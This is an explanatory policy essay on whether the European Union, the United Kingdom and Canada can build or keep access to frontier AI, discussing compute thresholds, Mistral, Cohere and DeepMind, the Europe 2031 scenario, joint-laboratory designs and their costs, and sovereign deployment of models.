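# Can the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada Catch Up in Frontier AI?

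## What the frontier is and where the EU, the UK and Canada start from

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. One such model can write software, work through a mathematical proof and carry out a long task on a computer. A few American companies build most of these models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada have large economies and strong universities, and researchers in all three did some of the work behind the technology, but no company headquartered in any of them has built a frontier model. Policymakers in Brussels, London and Ottawa are now debating whether the three can catch up and whether trying is worth the money.

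Developers train a model by using thousands of AI chips to process a huge body of text, images and code and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can download and run them.

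### Two definitions of the frontier

A frontier model is most simply defined as one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far, and a frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains such models. Individual tests become less useful for telling models apart as the models improve, so Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and chips, combines many tests into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to compare models over time. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

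Capability is an awkward legal criterion, though, because nobody knows it for certain until training ends, and it depends on which tests one picks. Training compute is easier to estimate in advance, because a developer has to secure the chips first and can work out roughly how many arithmetic operations the run will take. Models trained with more compute also tend to do better, so compute can serve as a proxy for capability.

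The best-known threshold of this kind is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take about nine and a half months to perform that many. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run count towards the total. The Act covers developers as soon as they start a run that they intend to take past the threshold, but the heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, according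 to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, and California still has choices to make about which companies the rules should cover.

A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. That spring, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The Act requires a Californian state department to recommend each year, starting no later than January 2027, whether to update the definitions. If the threshold stays the same, a country could host a developer that exceeds it in 2029 and still be far behind the best models. A strong model can also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI put Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models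 of mid-2025, at about half the Californian threshold, though it marked that estimate as speculative.

### Mistral and Cohere as boundary cases

The compute threshold is now used to classify countries as well as companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI rules of nineteen countries and the EU. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or laws give it some leverage over how others' models are used. A jurisdiction counts as a host only if a developer headquartered there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. France, Germany, the UK and Canada are all middle powers under this definition. France and Canada are the boundary cases, because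 Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but below the threshold.

Older estimates from Epoch AI give some idea of the distance. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Two of them came from companies with headquarters in the EU, the UK or Canada, and both were Mistral's. No Cohere model was on the list. The larger of Mistral's two, Mistral Large 2, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than a twentieth of the figure for Grok-3. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". On these estimates, Mistral Large 2 is above that threshold but below California's threshold for a frontier model.

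Mistral launched a preview of a bigger model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026, two months after the study closed its data. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at any one time, and the company trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Mistral gave no figure for training compute, but *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training lasted roughly two months, which is enough for a crude estimate. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 3,800 chips would do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in sixty days, or 4 × 10²⁵ if Mistral used faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout. Later rounds of reinforcement learning would add to this, but they would have to more than double even the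 higher figure to reach 10²⁶. France therefore very probably remains below that threshold.

The picture is similar for capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Mistral's Large 4 a score of 38 on its index, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored higher (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Mistral calls the model competitive with the strongest open models anywhere, and its results on some narrower tests, especially in cybersecurity, support that claim.

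### Location, ownership and access

According to the study, the UK hosts no frontier developer, even though Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Explaining this requires separating three facts that people often confuse: where a laboratory is, who owns it, and who may use what it makes.

Google DeepMind is located largely in Britain, with big teams in California, and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, which has its headquarters in Mountain View. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are Google DeepMind's: four versions of Gemini and two of the video generator Veo. Counting by the laboratory's address can give the UK all six, while counting by the parent company's headquarters gives it none. Schwab and colleagues count by the developer's headquarters, and their classification of the UK makes sense if the developer is Google and the London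 laboratory is a division of it.

Counting that way fits the study's purpose, which is to examine whether a state can regulate at the point where a model's capabilities are set. The study describes middle powers as governing models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". That is somewhat overstated for Britain, because DeepMind's British company pays British taxes and Parliament could pass laws about what goes on in its offices. Britain also gets the salaries, the trained people and the companies that former employees found. But Alphabet decides where to train Gemini, what to release and on what terms, and it could move the work elsewhere. DeepMind's London base would be of limited help to a government that wanted to keep a model running through a dispute with Washington.

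Access is a separate matter again. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Because the order applied by nationality, a directive in the same terms addressed to Google would, on its face, have covered the British staff in London who had helped to build the model.

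Open weights, however, make it less important to own or host an AI developer. A hospital in Lyon that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. But the hospital still needs chips, and someone else will decide whether to release a next version.

### Three starting points

Canada's strength is in research. Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 and, with support from the Canadian research institute CIFAR, kept working on neural networks through the long period when most of the field had given up on them. Yoshua Bengio built a second research centre in Montreal, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, built a third in Edmonton. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that the field turned to neural networks. Google bought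 their start-up within months, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. In 2017 the federal government committed C$125 million to the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, generally regarded as the world's first national AI strategy. The money went mainly to research posts and institutes in the three cities, at a time when large computing clusters were not yet an obvious purchase. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere in 2019, had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

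Britain came closest to owning a frontier laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, when it had almost no revenue. Under Google it produced AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian research group, in 2023. It is hard to say what DeepMind would have become on its own, since much of its work after 2014 depended on Google's money and chips. The British state also has an unusual asset in the AI Security Institute, which tests other developers' frontier models. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Moonshot's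 Kimi K3.

The EU's strength is spread across many universities and research institutes, including Inria in France and Germany's technical universities. A group at LMU Munich did much of the work behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. American companies noticed the talent early, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015. Mistral grew partly out of the American companies' presence. Its three founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, studied at French institutions and then worked for Google DeepMind and Meta. They left to start the company in 2023, when OpenAI had already released GPT-4.

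The EU, the UK and Canada all have people who can make models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists cumulative counts of publicly documented AI models up to 2025: 1,618 for the United States, 849 for China, 229 for the UK, 141 for France and 125 for Canada. The counts include small and obscure models, so they measure activity and are weak evidence about the frontier.

### What catching up could mean

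People who say that Europe or Canada should catch up may mean different things. The most demanding goal is for a laboratory in the region to train a model that matches the best. That target keeps moving, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They conclude that only a handful of states could keep pace.

A more modest aim is to shorten the capability lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. A follower could cut its lag to six months without ever leading in anything. Whether a six-month lag matters depends on the use. A firm that drafts contracts would hardly notice it, but it might matter to a team defending a power grid against attackers who have the newer model.

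Others care mostly about industrial share, meaning how much of the revenue, skilled work and tax from AI ends up at home. This does not require a frontier model, because the money could come from chip-making equipment, data centres or software built on someone else's model. The AI Index finds that applications are less concentrated in a few countries than models or compute.

Secure access means being able to keep using good models whatever another government decides. Much of the discussion of "sovereign AI" is about this, though the phrase can mean anything from owning the whole supply chain to keeping a copy of an open-weight model on a local server. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states could control inference, deployment and data, even if they can't train frontier models.

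These aims compete for the same money, and there are four views on how to spend it. Supporters of the first want the EU, the UK and Canada to build a frontier laboratory, alone or with allies, believing that anyone without one will depend on those who have one. A second group would back national companies such as Mistral and Cohere below the frontier, arguing that a somewhat weaker model under one's own control is good enough for most purposes. A third would buy access to the best American models and bargain for reliable terms using the steps in the chip supply chain that few others can perform, such as making lithography machines. A fourth would put adoption first, expecting most of the economic gain to come from using AI well, whoever built it.

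## The case for building a frontier laboratory, alone or with allies

People who want the EU, the UK or Canada to have a frontier laboratory usually argue that the best AI will determine how rich and secure a country is, and that weaker models are a poor substitute. They usually add that foreign suppliers can cut off access, and that the cost of entry is rising so fast that a country that waits may never be able to afford it. Anyone who rejects one of these four premises can reasonably prefer a cheaper policy.

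### The four premises

In *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues expect AI to change economies at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within years instead of decades. They think a lead in AI compounds, because the leading laboratories already use their own models to write code and run research for the next ones. There is some hard evidence that a lead would also matter for security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. If a state has such a model months before its rivals do, it can patch its own systems and break into theirs.

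The economic half of the premise is still a forecast. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike objects that adoption could be slow. She adds that if several models become interchangeable, competition would push prices down, and most of the gain could go to chip suppliers and to the firms that use the models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who has estimated the cost of a joint laboratory, grants that a few months' lead in research matters little when a product takes two years to reach the market. He expects the lead to matter more as AI also speeds up design and production.

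The EU's own advisers support the second premise. In April 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI, convened an Expert Forum of more than 100 people from AI developers, investors, universities, think tanks and governments. The forum's findings, published in July in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (European Commission, 2026), describe weaker models as "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. Customers seem to agree. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026) reports that European model developers earn less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Revenue is an imperfect measure of quality, since the American companies also had a head start and sell through the big cloud providers, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to marketing. The premise would weaken if free models kept matching the frontier within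 a few months.

The third premise became much more persuasive in June 2026, when the American licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models. Europe had already faced restricted access in April, when Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of partners so that they could secure their software. According to Juijn and colleagues, no European company was among them, though Britain's AI Security Institute was invited to test the model. Access could also shrink without any hostile decision, because an American company may serve its home customers first if chips are scarce.

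The argument about cost comes mainly from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year, the top of the range mentioned earlier. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion in 2027 would be followed by one costing about $12 billion in 2029 and one costing about $43 billion in 2030. The Expert Forum likewise thought that the next one to two years could be decisive.

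Rising costs are a reason to hurry, but they also make the commitment open-ended. A government that pays for one frontier model will be at the frontier for perhaps a few months. To stay there, it must also pay for the next model or build a business that earns enough to fund it.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

*Europe 2031* did more than any other text to spread these premises. It does not recommend building a European frontier model, though it is often read that way. Its seven writers are researchers, think-tank staff and investors. They say on the scenario's *About* page (2026) that they do not mean it as a prediction, and they thank Leicht for input that heavily shaped the storyline.

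The story follows a Commission official and her friend, the founder of a start-up in San Francisco. It retells real events up to June 2026 and then turns to fiction. In August 2026 the German chancellor comes home from California convinced that AI will transform everything. His technical advisers want to remove every obstacle to building data centres, but his political advisers, who want something voters will accept, win the argument. Europe puts €2 billion into a non-profit laboratory, announces more data centres and proposes that critical public services run only on European cloud and AI software by 2032.

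In 2027 a Chinese company publishes a model with Mythos's hacking skills, and a wave of ransomware follows. The public bodies that switched early to European AI have the weakest defences and pay the ransoms. Washington and Beijing then restrict the release of open frontier models, which removes Europe's alternative to closed American ones. By 2028 the leading European company is still about eighteen months behind, but models now improve so quickly that this lag spans many generations, up from one in 2023.

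In one scenario, the United States rations AI by country in 2029 and halves the computing capacity that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. A year later, the leading American AI company is buying struggling European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories, while southern Europe falls into a debt crisis. In 2031 the US government demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Europe can then become an American protectorate, turn to China or face both powers alone.

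*Europe 2031* recommends that Europe build leverage. It calls for tens of gigawatts of data centres on European soil, built with American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to their models. It also proposes a small coalition in which the Netherlands, Germany and France join countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It would make it easier for firms to dismiss staff while giving the people affected generous support, as Denmark does. It also favours investment in robotics and industrial AI, and asks politicians to show voters what AI could do for them. It says Europe has probably missed its chance in language models. Juijn said in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that Europe should assume by default that it has lost that competition, while still funding new approaches that might overtake today's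 models.

So a person can accept all four premises and still not want a laboratory. Whether that is consistent depends on how much they trust the access deals. Frederike notes that in the scenario Washington cuts Europe's computing capacity through a routine decision made under scarcity, which no legal guarantee could prevent. She means this as a criticism of the whole programme, but a supporter of building a laboratory could use it as an argument for one, because a country that has trained its own model does not need the guarantee. Her other main criticism, which applies to both camps, is that the scenario describes the consequences of doing too little in vivid detail but leaves out the consequences of spending hundreds of billions on premises that turn out to be false.

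### Designs for a joint laboratory

Nobody expects Canada or Britain to fund a frontier laboratory alone, and nearly all the published designs are for joint ventures. The design closest to government is the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. They promised the best-funded non-profit AI laboratory in the world, with money from states, companies and philanthropists. CFG supports the plan and, in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, also proposes a "CERN for AI" as a longer-term step. Like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together, it would be jointly governed, and it would have enough compute to train frontier models.

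A third design comes from seven research institutes, including Mila in Montreal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Technical University of Munich. In the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), they argue that "bridge powers" (countries other than the United States and China) could build competitive frontier models by pooling compute, researchers and data. Leicht's version is the most expensive and would ideally include the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

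These plans differ first over who pays. The blueprint relies on public computing capacity that the EU already has or plans, which it values at more than €20 billion. In the Franco-German plan, public and charitable money funds the early research, and private investors then fund whatever succeeds. The Expert Forum was more cautious about state funding. Its members stressed that private investment drives frontier AI everywhere and wanted governments to start with the obstacles: too little compute and power, too little capital for growing companies, and unclear rules on training data. Some would add public money for a few risky bets. Leicht thinks treasuries should treat a frontier model like a warplane, which they buy because they need it, even though it never earns back its price.

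A laboratory that needs approval from all twenty-seven EU member states to change direction will not keep up with OpenAI. CFG wants a board that has both technical and political members and can make decisions without consensus. Its model for the founding leadership is the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which Matt Clifford helped to set up quickly with strong political backing. Leicht would go further and organise the laboratory like a private company, with as much autonomy as possible. Each member country would appoint one person to deal with it.

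All the designs need people who have trained very large models, and most of those people work for American companies. CFG recommends competitive salaries, scientific freedom and teams of mixed nationality. Leicht would hire engineers away from the American laboratories and give them enormous computing power. The blueprint is more optimistic about the people already available, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers "originate from or work in" countries other than the United States and China. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the count would include a French researcher who has spent ten years at Google in California.

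Countries would find it harder to agree on a site, because the host country gets the jobs and its courts and ministers get power over the laboratory. Pooling existing computers in several countries would avoid some of that disagreement. But CFG also wants sensitive research done in-house under tight security, which is easier in one place.

The partners would also have to decide who owns the finished model. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest for one public project, requires an open model. European users could not lose access to it, but American and Chinese competitors could use it too, as could countries that had paid nothing. A closed model would give its owners an advantage and some bargaining power, but they would have to agree on what happens if one member falls out with the others. Without that agreement, a small country would depend on France and Germany instead of the United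 States.

The designs also have different aims. CFG wants the Franco-German laboratory to concentrate on reliable AI, meaning models that behave predictably and whose workings people can inspect. That could be valuable, and the big companies may well neglect it. But if the second premise is right, a very reliable model that is a year behind would still be a poor substitute for the best models. A laboratory meant to protect Europe from losing access to those models has to match them on general capability.

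### What $500 billion would mean

In June 2026 Leicht estimated that a competitive frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, a figure he called an educated guess. That sum would include about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, nearly 800 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4.

The project would cost $125 billion a year if the spending were spread evenly. In 2025 the EU's GDP was roughly $21 trillion, Japan's $4.3 trillion, the UK's $4 trillion, Canada's $2.3 trillion, South Korea's $1.9 trillion, Australia's $1.8 trillion and New Zealand's $0.3 trillion. The members' combined GDP was therefore about $35.6 trillion, and the project would cost 0.35 per cent of that each year. NATO members have promised to raise core defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035, ten times that share. If every member paid in proportion to its economy, Canada would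 pay about $8 billion a year, the UK $14 billion and the EU countries $74 billion.

Each remaining member's share of the cost grows as others drop out. Leicht suspects that Britain, Japan and South Korea would prefer their own deals with Washington, and he would start with Canada and as much of Europe as would join. If the members were Canada and the whole EU, the share would rise to 0.54 per cent of GDP, and Canada would pay about $12 billion a year. Leicht also expects the total cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it at about $600 billion by now.

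Another estimate is higher. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager helped to shape, concentrates on access to foreign models because of the "extremely high costs" of a European frontier project. According to Nič, it estimates those costs at about €800 billion for the first three years. That is some €267 billion a year, more than double Leicht's annual figure, and would be 1.4 per cent of GDP if the EU paid alone. Estimates this far apart show that nobody knows the cost well. Rich countries that believe the four premises could afford either amount, though both are far beyond a digital ministry's budget. The EU countries' $74 billion under Leicht's plan would equal about a third of the Union's annual budget.

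It is also easier to show that a frontier laboratory is affordable than that it is worth the money. A new fighter jet stays useful for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within a year. Leicht, who thinks an allied laboratory is the only sure protection against losing access, doubts that any treasury would pay for it. The laboratory would have no obvious customers, and the US government would have many ways to obstruct it.

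### What governments and companies have started

The EU has so far committed to something much smaller. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), a single winner would train an open general-purpose model of at least 400 billion parameters, designed to beat the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The winner would get up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year.

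On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. In its notice, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* (2026), the Commission promises a model in all 24 official EU languages that will perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". Domyn (2026) confirmed the allocation of computing time and called it one of the largest the EU has ever granted. That is plausible, since the four winners of an earlier EU contest shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland. The EUROPA model is to have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027, according to 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, and two German Fraunhofer institutes are partners. In October Domyn released a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on the EuroHPC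 machine Leonardo.

EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of roughly H100 class. If the whole network had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which is a generous assumption, EUROPA's 2.5 per cent share would be 2,500. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a third of California's threshold for a frontier model, and about what Mistral probably used for the first training of Large 4. Domyn could add chips from the supercomputer it is building with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. Without a lot of extra compute, though, the result is likely to be a useful European open model and very unlikely to be a frontier one.

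The Franco-German laboratory has made less progress. Its founders planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, but Juijn and colleagues report that it had not launched by the end of that quarter. By their account, its advisers could not agree on its purpose. Some thought language models were a dead end and wanted a new approach, while others wanted to specialise in science or industry. The French government and the EU were short of money, and Germany was spending on its army. The laboratory needed money to attract top researchers, but it was hard to raise any before they had joined. In July the Commission was still promising updates on the Initiative.

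Private companies have moved faster in pursuing other research paths. AMI Labs in Paris, which the French researcher Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, works on world models. These learn to predict how a physical environment will change, and LeCun believes they can do things that text-trained models cannot. In London, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly through trial and error and rely much less on human text.

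If either approach worked, Europe would not have to win the current race, which it is losing. But a good idea does not make up for a shortage of chips. Discussing DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model impressed Brussels in early 2025, Juijn and colleagues argue that more compute makes clever shortcuts easier to find, and that rivals with more chips can soon use the same shortcuts. An American company could also buy what Europe develops, as Google bought DeepMind. In their scenario, the European laboratory makes a breakthrough in world models for robots, and an American company hires the researchers and buys the firms.

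### Coordination, speed and the CERN comparison

Supporters take coordination more seriously than any other objection, and most respond by proposing a smaller group. Juijn and colleagues would work with a handful of willing states instead of all twenty-seven EU members, and CFG wants to end decisions by consensus. This would speed things up but do less to solve disputes over money, because parliaments that pay billions usually want contracts, jobs and a say in return, and each member of a smaller group pays more. There has been trouble over the Franco-German laboratory's purpose even though that project began with only two governments and the Commission.

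Europe can move quickly under pressure. In the scenario's epilogue, the former official recalls how governments rolled out Covid vaccines in record time and built liquefied gas terminals after Russia invaded Ukraine. But in both cases the public could see the emergency and the engineers knew what to build. The Grand Challenge went from launch to award in four months, which is fast for the EU, but its winner won't deliver until 2027. By then, many more models will probably have passed the Californian threshold.

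CERN shows that rival states can share a costly laboratory for decades, and CFG values its example of teams drawn from more than 100 nationalities. In other ways it is a poor guide. CERN publishes its discoveries, so its members have little to fight over, whereas a frontier model is a commercial and military asset. CFG concedes that intellectual property and the movement of data across borders would need careful handling. CERN could also take its time. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and the machine first ran in 2008, and no competitor was about to start a better one. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, and Leicht's project would cost roughly 80 times as much. The comparison works better for a research institute like the one CFG describes than for a competitor to OpenAI.

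Critics also doubt that officials can pick a winner, and the Grand Challenge lends that doubt some support. Its entry requirement is a minimum number of parameters, which is easy to check but a poor guide to quality. Mistral's Large 4 is well over twice the minimum size and still trails several Chinese open models. One reply is that if EUROPA disappoints, the EU will have lost only a fortieth of its supercomputer time for a year. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, argues that the expertise gained matters more than the model. Another reply is that officials could back several teams and drop the weak ones, which is closer to how venture investors work and fits the Expert Forum's advice to make selective bets. But that only works while each bet is cheap. At $125 billion a year, there is money for one laboratory at most, and someone has to choose who runs it.

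Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (2024) warned about the cost of catching up with the leaders. Nič quotes contributors to the *Transformative AI Strategy* as calling a half-hearted attempt probably the worst path of all. On the supporters' own premises, that seems right. If governments spent a few billion euros on a laboratory whose models were respectable but a year behind, they would still depend on the same American companies for the models that matter. Such a laboratory could still be worth having for languages, public services and training people, but those are arguments for a cheaper kind of laboratory.

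Even a fully funded project would depend on the United States at the start. It would need Nvidia's chips and, Leicht thinks, American coding tools, because engineers without those tools would fall further behind every month. Washington could refuse to supply either, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence. He answers that the allies would have to threaten to withhold their own supplies, such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips. A threat strong enough to free three million chips might also secure access to finished American models, at a small fraction of the price. The supporters' best reply is that the allies would have to defend that access in every new dispute, while a country that has trained its own model can keep running it.

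## The case for national AI companies and open models below the frontier

A government that accepts a weaker model can get some of the same protection for far less than $500 billion. Supporters of this approach point to ministries, armies, hospitals and banks, which hold data they are not allowed to send abroad and run services they cannot stop. Much of these institutions' work, such as searching case files or maintaining old software, can be done with a good model, even if it is not the world's strongest. But the model must be governed by the country's own law and come from a supplier that no foreign government can order to switch it off.

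The people who make this case most forcefully also sell sovereign AI. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, described the alternative as "digital serfdom". According to Fortune (2026), he wants democracies to stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and to control their systems from end to end. Gomez would profit from that change, but the American order of June 2026 supported his argument by keeping Anthropic's two best models offline for nearly three weeks. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that regulated customers now ask for "business continuity" above all.

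The other legal worry is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities require a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt. The Act can also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States, which may include Mistral and Cohere. Using a European or Canadian supplier therefore reduces the risk, but the surest protection is a supplier that never holds the data.

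### How a national AI company works

Cohere and Mistral sell mainly to organisations, and they will install a model and its supporting software on the customer's own servers or in a private part of a cloud. Their engineers connect the model to the customer's documents and may train it further on the customer's records. If the network has no outside connection, the supplier cannot read the queries, withdraw the model or change its behaviour, which is a stronger guarantee than a promise in a contract. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* defines sovereignty as this kind of control over data, models, compute and the finished system.

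Private installation is easiest with small models. Cohere designed Command A, its main model of 2025, to run on two chips. Mistral Large 4, by contrast, has a trillion parameters, which fill a terabyte of memory at one byte each. Holding them takes a server with about eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. The model saves computation by using only 49 billion parameters at a time, but all of them have to be in memory. The customer's server may also sit idle at night, while OpenAI can share its chips among users around the world. Private deployment is therefore likely to cost more per task unless the customer keeps its machines busy.

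The companies earn their money from licences, usage fees and engineering work. Mistral also rents out computing capacity.

### Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Canada's stake

In April 2026 Cohere announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha, a German company that sells AI mainly to governments and regulated industries. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million to Cohere's next funding round (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). By late October Cohere was in the final steps of acquiring Aleph Alpha and had also bought Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity start-up (Rieger, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*).

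The deal gives Cohere a base in Germany and a rich backer with its own cloud business. Germany's gain is less clear. A Canadian owner is no problem if allies are willing to share their sovereignty, but a German ministry that wanted a German supplier will no longer have this one.

On 29 October 2026, during a summit with the EU in Montreal, Prime Minister Mark Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion to buying shares in Cohere. Carney's office lists the conditions in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere must keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada. By 2030 it must also create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in the country. It will invest in research partnerships, create openings for students and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government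 will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress. The infrastructure commitment is slightly larger than the government's maximum investment, though much of it will presumably be spent on chips from Nvidia, which also owns shares in Cohere.

Canada's money is part of a round in which Cohere wants to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) lists Schwarz Group as the lead investor and Nvidia, Bell Ventures, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures among the others. Cohere announced only the first close and declined to say how much of the C$7 billion had been committed, though its chief financial officer said the close included "most of it". The valuation appears to include the new money, so if Cohere raises the full C$7 billion and Canada invests its full amount at the same price as everyone else, Canada will own about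 4.5 per cent of the company.

Gomez called Cohere the largest AI company outside the United States and China (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Its valuation would be slightly higher than Mistral's, at about $25.5 billion against $24 billion, but only if its funding round is filled. Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September, while its customer count grew twentyfold to 300. On those figures, the average customer pays about an eighth as much as a year earlier, presumably because many of the new customers are small or still trying the product out.

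The investment came four months after Ottawa published AI for All, its new national AI strategy. Carney's office says the government wants to build advanced AI at home, help Canadian businesses use it and create opportunities for Canadian talent. The Cohere stake mainly serves the first aim. It also departs from the 2017 strategy, which mostly funded researchers, while foreign companies earned much of the money from Canadian ideas. This time Ottawa will share in Cohere's profits or losses.

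### Mistral's money, data centres and models

Mistral has raised money faster than any other European AI developer. In September 2025 ASML led a €1.7 billion round that valued the company at €11.7 billion, investing €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of the shares. A year later Samsung led a €3 billion round at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Some of this is public money. Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance took part, as did the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose investors include the European Commission, according to KIberblick's *Mistral* (2026). Even so, €3 billion is less than 1 per cent of Leicht's estimate for a frontier laboratory, and Anthropic's valuation is nearly 40 times Mistral's.

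Asplund estimates in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* that Mistral's recurring revenue was about $400 million a year in January 2026. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told them the company is on track for $1 billion by the end of the year. Mistral has a little over 125 large customers, including Airbus and HSBC. If they provided nearly all of that $1 billion, each would pay about $8 million a year on average, so losing a few would hurt the company.

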